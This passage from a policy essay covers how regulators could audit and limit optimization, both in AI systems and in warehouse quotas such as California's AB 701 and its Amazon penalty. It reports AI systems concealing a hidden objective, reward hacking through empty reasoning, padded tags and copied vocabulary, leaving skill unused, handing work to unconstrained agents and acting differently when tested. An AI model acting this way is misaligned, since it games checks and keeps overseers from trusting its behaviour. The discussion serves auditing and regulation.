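An auditor can also test whether a company is serving the model it claims to serve. In *Model Equality Testing* (2024), Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin compared text from 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models with text from the versions Meta had published. Eleven did not match. A regulator holding a deposited model could use the same method to catch a company that had replaced it without saying so. But the test only detects a difference and doesn't measure it in nats, so the regulator couldn't use it to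 tell a permitted change from a forbidden one.

Finding an unknown objective is much harder. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to do whatever it believed reward models would score highly, whether or not users wanted it, and to conceal this. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what was wrong. The three with access to the weights and training data found the hidden objective, but the fourth, which could only talk to the model, did not. One team's failure is weak evidence about what auditors can find by only talking to a model, and auditing tools have improved since. But the test is close to the case a regulator would face, because the hidden objective was a form of over-optimization.

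### Measuring how hard a system tries

None of these tests gives a number for how strongly a system optimizes. MacDermott and colleagues (2024) propose one in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*. The auditor picks a candidate objective U and asks how well it predicts the system's choices. For a single choice among N options, the prediction is:

p(a) proportional to exp(s·U(a))

Here s is how strongly the imagined system pursues U. The auditor finds the value of s that best fits the real choices. The score is the average of log(N·p(a)), which measures how much better the prediction is than a blind guess.

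Take a dispatcher program that chooses among four routes, with speed scores of 3, 2, 1 and 0:

| What the program does | Goal-directedness towards speed |
|---|---|
| Always takes the fastest route | 1.39 |
| Picks at random between the two fastest | 0.45 |
| Always takes the second-fastest | 0.10 |
| Picks at random among all four | 0 |

The maximizer gets the highest possible score, log 4, and the program that behaves like a quantilizer gets about a third of that. This score looks like the measure of optimization that Taylor et al. couldn't find in 2016.

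The score has a serious weakness as a legal standard, though. A program that always takes the second-fastest route scores only 0.10 for speed, but it scores 1.39 for the objective "take the second-fastest route". Any perfectly predictable program gets the top score for some objective. The score is therefore useful only if the auditor already knows the right objective to test, and a company accused of maximizing speed can propose another objective that fits its data equally well. The auditor must also know which options the system considered, which is much harder for a language model with an enormous number of possible answers than for a program choosing among four routes.

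*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Garbacea and colleagues, 2025) takes a more practical approach by measuring how much of its ability a model uses. The researchers measured a model's skill at the parts of a task, calculated how well it should do on the whole task, and compared that with how well it did. A model that measures blocks accurately when told to, but guesses their heights when told to build a tower, has the skill and isn't using it. Most of the models they tested did not use their full ability, and telling them to try harder made only a moderate difference.

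This measure separates capability from effort, which a limit on perplexity can't do. But it only covers effort on the task the user set, and a model may put little effort into that task and a great deal into something else. An auditor who treated a low score as proof of mildness would also reward models for hiding their skill. And if a company trained a model to perform badly on the parts of a task, the model's measured effort on the whole task would look suspiciously high, or even exceed 100%.

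### Effects on people

The most direct check is to measure the harm without examining the software. Platforms can do this well because they can run experiments. The SEC's proposal cited A/B tests, in which a firm changes one thing and compares the results, as a way to measure how a conflict of interest affects investors.

Suppose that a regulator orders a video app to stop ranking by watch time and wants to know whether people then watch less. The app assigns users at random to the old or the new feed. If daily viewing varies between users with a standard deviation of σ, and the regulator wants to detect a change of δ, the usual rule of thumb is:

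users per group ≈ 16·σ²/δ²

With σ at 40 minutes and δ at one minute, the rule gives 25,600 users in each group, a tiny fraction of a large platform's audience. A test of that size has an 80% chance of detecting a real one-minute change.

Outsiders can rarely run such experiments because they don't control the feed. Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act helps a little. Under detailed rules that took effect in October 2025, it lets approved researchers request internal data from the largest platforms to study systemic risks. Researchers could ask for the results of experiments a platform has already run, such as TikTok's comparison of users with and without its protections against repetitive feeds, but the article doesn't let them order new ones. It also requires platforms to explain the design and logic of their recommenders to regulators on request.

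Detecting a change in rare harms takes much more data. The reported 12.4% fall in rider accidents in Suzhou could be distinguished from chance only if there had been at least about 470 accidents in the earlier period and the later period was equally long. Shanghai recorded 117 accidents among couriers and riders in 2017. At that level, accidents would have to fall by about a quarter in a year for an auditor to be reasonably sure the change wasn't due to chance. Near misses, red-light violations and average speeds can be recorded more often, so a change shows up sooner, but they are proxies, and a platform can improve them without making riders safer.

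Even a clear change in the results doesn't show what caused it. If riders have fewer accidents, the platform may have relaxed its deadlines, or the city may have built cycle lanes. The cause matters less when the rule itself limits a result. An inspector can check a 30-minute minimum delivery time from the order records alone.

The table lists what each kind of evidence can establish about the six things a rule can limit.

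| Limit on | Documents | Training records and internal access | Outputs alone | Effects on people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The objective | What the company says it is | Yes, for the objective used in training | Weak hints | No |
| The data | What the company says it uses | Yes | Often, by changing one input | No |
| The target | Yes, if the company states a range | Yes | Often, if the system's results are visible | Yes, for something like packing speed |
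| The distance from ordinary behaviour | Only if the form asks for figures | Yes, with the reference model | Only for fairly common events | No |
| The effort spent searching | Only if the form asks for figures | Yes, from code and computing records | Sometimes, with specially chosen problems | No |
| The results | No | Rarely needed | Yes, with enough samples | Yes, but slowly for rare harms |

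## Costs, incentives and enforcement

Catching a company that breaks a limit achieves little if the company earns more from the breach than it pays in penalties. Its gain depends partly on the cost of complying, which researchers disagree about.

### The price of restraint

Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind expect satisficers and quantilizers to reduce performance too much because these designs restrict an agent's planning and execution uniformly. A quantilizing coding agent would choose at random among decent options whether it was changing a bank's payment system or fixing a typo, where the best fix is harmless. But the researchers also note that most ways of limiting optimization remain untested in frontier systems, so nobody has measured the loss they predict.

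The usual reply is that restraint is free once a system reaches the point where further optimization does harm. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, call this point the hacking threshold. For best-of-n and some related methods, they prove that true quality can follow only four paths as optimization increases:

- It keeps rising, so any limit costs something.
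- It rises and then falls, so a limit at the threshold is free.
- It falls and then rises, so a limit can leave the system stuck in the dip.
- It falls from the start, so the best choice is not to optimize at all.

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a simple case of the first path. If a proxy overrates every answer by the same three points, it still ranks them correctly, and picking the top one does no harm. So a flaw in the proxy doesn't by itself show that limiting optimization would leave the results no worse.

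A legal-reasoning model described in *Better Call Reward* (2026) seems to have followed the fourth path. Between steps 15 and 45 of its 476-step training run, the proxy score rose from −0.35 to −0.09 while accuracy on 84 test questions fell from 50% to 33%. On a larger set of 320 questions, the trained model got 141 wrong that it had answered correctly before training, and corrected only four of its earlier errors. Its developers would have lost nothing by stopping early. The trained model's answers had also grown longer, with more citations and legal jargon.

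Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, estimate where a limit starts to cost something. In their model, the best possible improvement in true quality is about:

σ·√(2·min(K, log(pM)))

Here K is the permitted KL divergence in nats, M is the number of human comparisons behind the reward model, p is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt, and σ is the spread of true quality. If a company has 300,000 comparisons and p is 1%, log(pM) is about 8. A limit of 2 nats then allows an improvement of 2σ, and a limit of 8 nats allows 4σ. Raising the limit to 20 nats adds no further improvement and risks over-optimization. In this example, DeepMind's objection is correct for the 2-nat limit, and the reply is correct for the 8-nat limit.

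The right limit also grows very slowly with data. To justify 16 nats, the company would need about 900 million comparisons. The formula closely fitted the researchers' experiments, though these used a large reward model in place of humans. The formula is a better guide to how a limit should change as data grows than to where it should start, because nobody can look up p.

Developers of reasoning models have reported both drawbacks and benefits from KL penalties. The *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) says the developers removed the penalty because, in early experiments, it kept the model from exploring and used a lot of computing power, since the reference model has to run too. *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) reports that training without the penalty easily collapsed, and that a β of just 0.0001 prevented this. Such a small weight hardly limits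 how far a model can move from the reference model, so the result is evidence that a weak penalty can be worth using, but not that a strict limit would be.

DeepMind's objection is most convincing where a program can check the answers, as in mathematics, and the reply is most convincing where a learned scorer judges them. The reply also assumes that somebody knows where the threshold is. Khalaf and colleagues' algorithm finds it, but needs examples with true scores. If Maier and colleagues are right that nobody can locate the threshold beforehand, a cautious limit will usually give up some real benefit.

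A limit on optimization can cost a company money even when society loses nothing by it. When a delivery platform pushes for speed until riders get hurt, the riders bear most of the harm and the platform benefits from the faster deliveries. A company in that position has a reason to break even a sensible limit, so whether it complies depends partly on the penalty.

### Warehouse quotas

California has limited the pace of warehouse work since January 2022 under *Assembly Bill No. 701* (LegiScan, 2021). The law defines a quota as a standard that requires a worker to work at a set speed or finish a set amount of work in a set time, with possible punishment for falling short. The California Department of Industrial Relations' *Frequently Asked questions on Warehouse Quotas (Assembly Bill 701)* lists examples that include 200 packages per hour and clearing a conveyor belt as fast as it runs.

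Employers must give each new worker a written description of every quota, including the number of tasks required and the possible punishment for missing it. They may not impose a quota that prevents workers from taking meal and rest breaks, using the toilet (including the walk there) or following safety law. Time spent following safety rules counts as productive time. A worker who thinks a quota made her miss a break can demand the last 90 days of her own speed data, and the employer has 21 days to supply it. The law applies to companies with at least 100 workers at one warehouse or 1,000 across the state.

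New York's Warehouse Worker Protection Act, passed in 2022, also requires written notice of quotas and forbids those that leave no time for breaks or the toilet. Oregon and Washington have adopted similar rules, according to KQED's *California Fines Amazon Nearly $6 Million for Breaking Warehouse Worker Safety Rules*.

California's law lets employers set quotas as demanding as they like, as long as workers have time to take breaks, use the toilet and lift safely.

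### Amazon's $5.9 million penalty

In June 2024, California announced a penalty of $5,901,700 against Amazon over two warehouses east of Los Angeles (California Department of Industrial Relations' *Labor Commissioner Cites Amazon Nearly $6 Million for Violating California’s Warehouse Quotas* (2024)). The state counted 59,017 violations between October 2023 and March 2024, at $100 each. 404 Media reported that 46,697 of these were at the Moreno Valley warehouse and the rest were in Redlands.

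Amazon replied that it has no fixed quotas. A spokesperson told CalMatters (2024) that the company judges workers against the performance of the whole site's team over a long period, and that workers can always see how they are doing. Carrie Stone, who works at Moreno Valley, said she got a written warning for missing her target by 1% without knowing what the target was. The labor commissioner, Lilia García-Brower, said that comparing workers with their peers was exactly the kind of system the law was meant to prevent.

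Her objection makes sense, because a target based on other workers' speed can keep rising. Suppose a warehouse warns the slowest 5% of its packers. If everyone works 10% faster to avoid a warning, the slowest 5% still get one, and the pace needed to avoid it is now 10% higher. An employer can't put such a target in writing beforehand as a number of packages. If the state's reading of the law prevails, the duty to disclose would therefore require employers to set a fixed number or stop punishing workers who miss the target.

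Amazon appealed, and García-Brower said her office would defend the penalty at a hearing, according to the Los Angeles Times (2024). CalMatters expected the appeals to take years. As of December 2026, more than four years after the state began its inspection, no outcome appears to be public.

### Too high, or only undisclosed?

The state penalized Amazon only for failing to give written notice, and it made no finding that the pace was too high. It had cited four other employers by then. Sun Journal reports fines of $318,000 for the food distributor Sysco and $1.3 million for the retailer Dollar General. There is no clear case of an employer being penalized under the law for setting a quota too high.

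Workers complained about the pace more often than about missing notices. The California Labor Commissioner’s Office's *AB 701 Legislative Report* counts 168 reports of violations in 2022, many of which made several allegations:

| Allegation | Reports |
|---|---|
| The quota prevents compliance with safety rules | 93 |
| It prevents use of the toilet | 87 |
| It prevents meal breaks | 75 |
| The employer gave no description of the quota | 68 |

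A missing notice is much easier to prove than an excessive quota. An inspector can check for the notice by asking the employer to produce it, but to show that a quota is too high, she has to work out how long the job takes when done properly.

In the state's example, a quota of 200 packages per hour comes to 1,600 packages over eight working hours. If rest breaks and trips to the toilet take 35 minutes, the worker has 445 minutes left, or about 16.7 seconds per package. The quota is lawful if lifting a package safely takes 16 seconds, but at 18 seconds the 1,600 packages fill all eight hours and leave no time for breaks. The case could depend on that two-second difference, and the employer could hire experts to dispute the timing, the mix of heavy and light packages and the length of the walk to the toilet.

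The disclosure rule also had some success without fines. The commissioner's office wrote to 1,105 employers in 2022 and got 361 replies, then sent investigators to most of the rest. García-Brower later reported "overwhelming compliance" by many employers and estimated that about 4,900 workers would receive quota notices. She said that Amazon "declined to engage".

The size of the penalty helps to explain both results. KQED reports that it concerned nearly 3,000 workers, or about $2,000 each over 20 weeks, which is $2.50 an hour for a 40-hour week. A written notice costs almost nothing, so a penalty of this size is a good reason to provide one. But if an hour of warehouse work costs the company $25, getting people to work 10% faster is also worth $2.50 an hour. A company that gained more than that from an unlawful pace would still profit after paying the full penalty.

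A company that cares only about money will break a limit if:

gain > chance of a penalty × size of the penalty

If the chance of a penalty is one in four, a 2.5% increase in speed is enough to make the breach profitable. Long appeals further reduce the penalty's real cost, because the company keeps the money in the meantime.

### Obeying the letter of a limit

A company can also keep to a limit on paper and defeat its purpose.

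A company can get around a rule by applying pressure in a way the rule doesn't mention. The Los Angeles Times reported a Moreno Valley worker's account of managers publicly scolding people they thought were too slow. In California, a work standard is legally a quota only if missing it can lead to an "adverse employment action", and it isn't clear that a scolding counts. A warehouse might therefore keep up the pace by replacing written warnings with public humiliation, and have no quota in the legal sense.

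AI systems in training do something similar without anyone planning it. *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* reports that a model sometimes left the space for its reasoning empty and went straight to the answer. When the researchers added a reward for length, some of its answers gained extra formatting tags, which earned the reward without adding any reasoning. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* cites a case in which a change to a prompt raised a system's score for its explanations from 23.1% to 80.0% by copying vocabulary, but the system got no better at identifying defects.

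The best protection is to define the limit by its effect on people. California's definition covers any speed standard backed by punishment, whatever the company calls it, so the state could reject Amazon's argument that it only compares workers with their peers.

An AI system or a company can also get around a limit by delegating the work. Demski and Garrabrant point out that a quantilizer has no special reason to preserve its own limit in the agents it builds. A company could likewise hire a contractor whose software maximizes.

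Labour law has dealt with outsourced responsibility for longer than AI policy has. California's quota law covers anyone who controls working conditions "directly or indirectly", including through a staffing agency, and it counts workers across companies under common control. A separate California law makes companies liable for some violations by their subcontractors. In 2021 the state used it to hold Amazon and Green Messengers, a delivery subcontractor, responsible for $5.3 million owed to 718 workers, according to the California Department of Industrial Relations. Both companies appealed. A similar rule for software would make a hospital responsible for an exhausting nursing rota even if an outside solver produced it and the hospital's own program optimized only mildly.

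The third way is to behave well only under test. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million of its diesel cars contained software that could recognize an official emissions test and reduce pollution during it. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides. Researchers had exposed the gap by measuring emissions during ordinary driving. In 2017 the company pleaded guilty in the United States and paid a criminal fine of $2.8 billion.

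Engineers at Volkswagen deliberately wrote software that detected emissions tests, so prosecutors could look for the people and documents behind it. An AI model might learn to recognize tests during training even though nobody at the company wanted it to. A law that punishes only deliberate cheating would miss the AI model, but a law based on comparing behaviour under test with behaviour in ordinary use would catch both.

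### What the regulator must prove

The remedies differ most in how much a regulator has to establish before anything changes.

| Remedy | What somebody must prove | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fine for not disclosing | The document is missing or incomplete | The system can go on as before |
| Fine for exceeding a limit | What the limit is, and that the system exceeded it | A small fine becomes a business expense |
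| Design order | The present design breaks the law | The replacement may be nearly as bad |
| Monitor | Enough to win in court or obtain a settlement | The monitor eventually leaves |
| Industry code | Nothing | Nobody has to obey |
| Liability to victims | Somebody suffered harm, and the system caused it | Many harms are rare or hard to trace |

Even when fines are large, a regulator must still prove a violation. Before the European Commission can fine a platform under the Digital Services Act, it must show that the platform's measures were inadequate. If the limit is vague, much of the argument will be about what it was.

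A design order can spare the judge from calculating the harm or naming a lawful number. Workers in California can ask a court to enforce the quota law, and where a quota has led to breaches of certain safety rules, the order can only suspend the quota and any punishment that resulted from it, according to the bill text published by Vote Smart. But the employer could replace a suspended quota of 200 packages per hour with one of 195, and the workers would have to go back to court. The law also gives employers a right to correct alleged violations when workers sue for penalties under a related statute, so an employer may lose little by waiting until somebody complains.

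A monitor with as much access as RealPage's can see the replacement before it is introduced. The regulator needs a strong case to get a monitor appointed, but after that the regulator no longer has to discover each new breach from outside, so a monitor best suits software that changes every week. An industry code of the kind Shanghai prefers is quicker to introduce and needs no case, and it can work while companies fear harsher measures.

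Liability makes a company pay for the harm whichever metric it pushed, but causation is hard to prove. A packer with a bad back would have to show that the quota injured her, even though she might have hurt herself at a slower pace too.

The law can move this burden to the company, as California already does for retaliation. If an employer punishes a worker within 90 days of her complaint about a quota or her first request that year for her speed data, the law presumes the punishment was unlawful unless the employer proves otherwise.

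A legislature could treat the pace of work in the same way. Under the present law, an injury rate at least 1.5 times the warehouse industry's average only prompts the commissioner to consider an investigation. A stricter law could presume that the quota at such a site is too high unless the employer proves otherwise. In 2023 the Redlands warehouse reported 8.9 serious injuries per 100 workers and Moreno Valley 6.3, against a state average of 4.8, according to CalMatters. The presumption would apply to Redlands, at 1.9 times the average, but not to Moreno Valley, at 1.3. The presumption would also make the injury rate a target, and employers near the threshold could stay below it by discouraging workers from reporting injuries.
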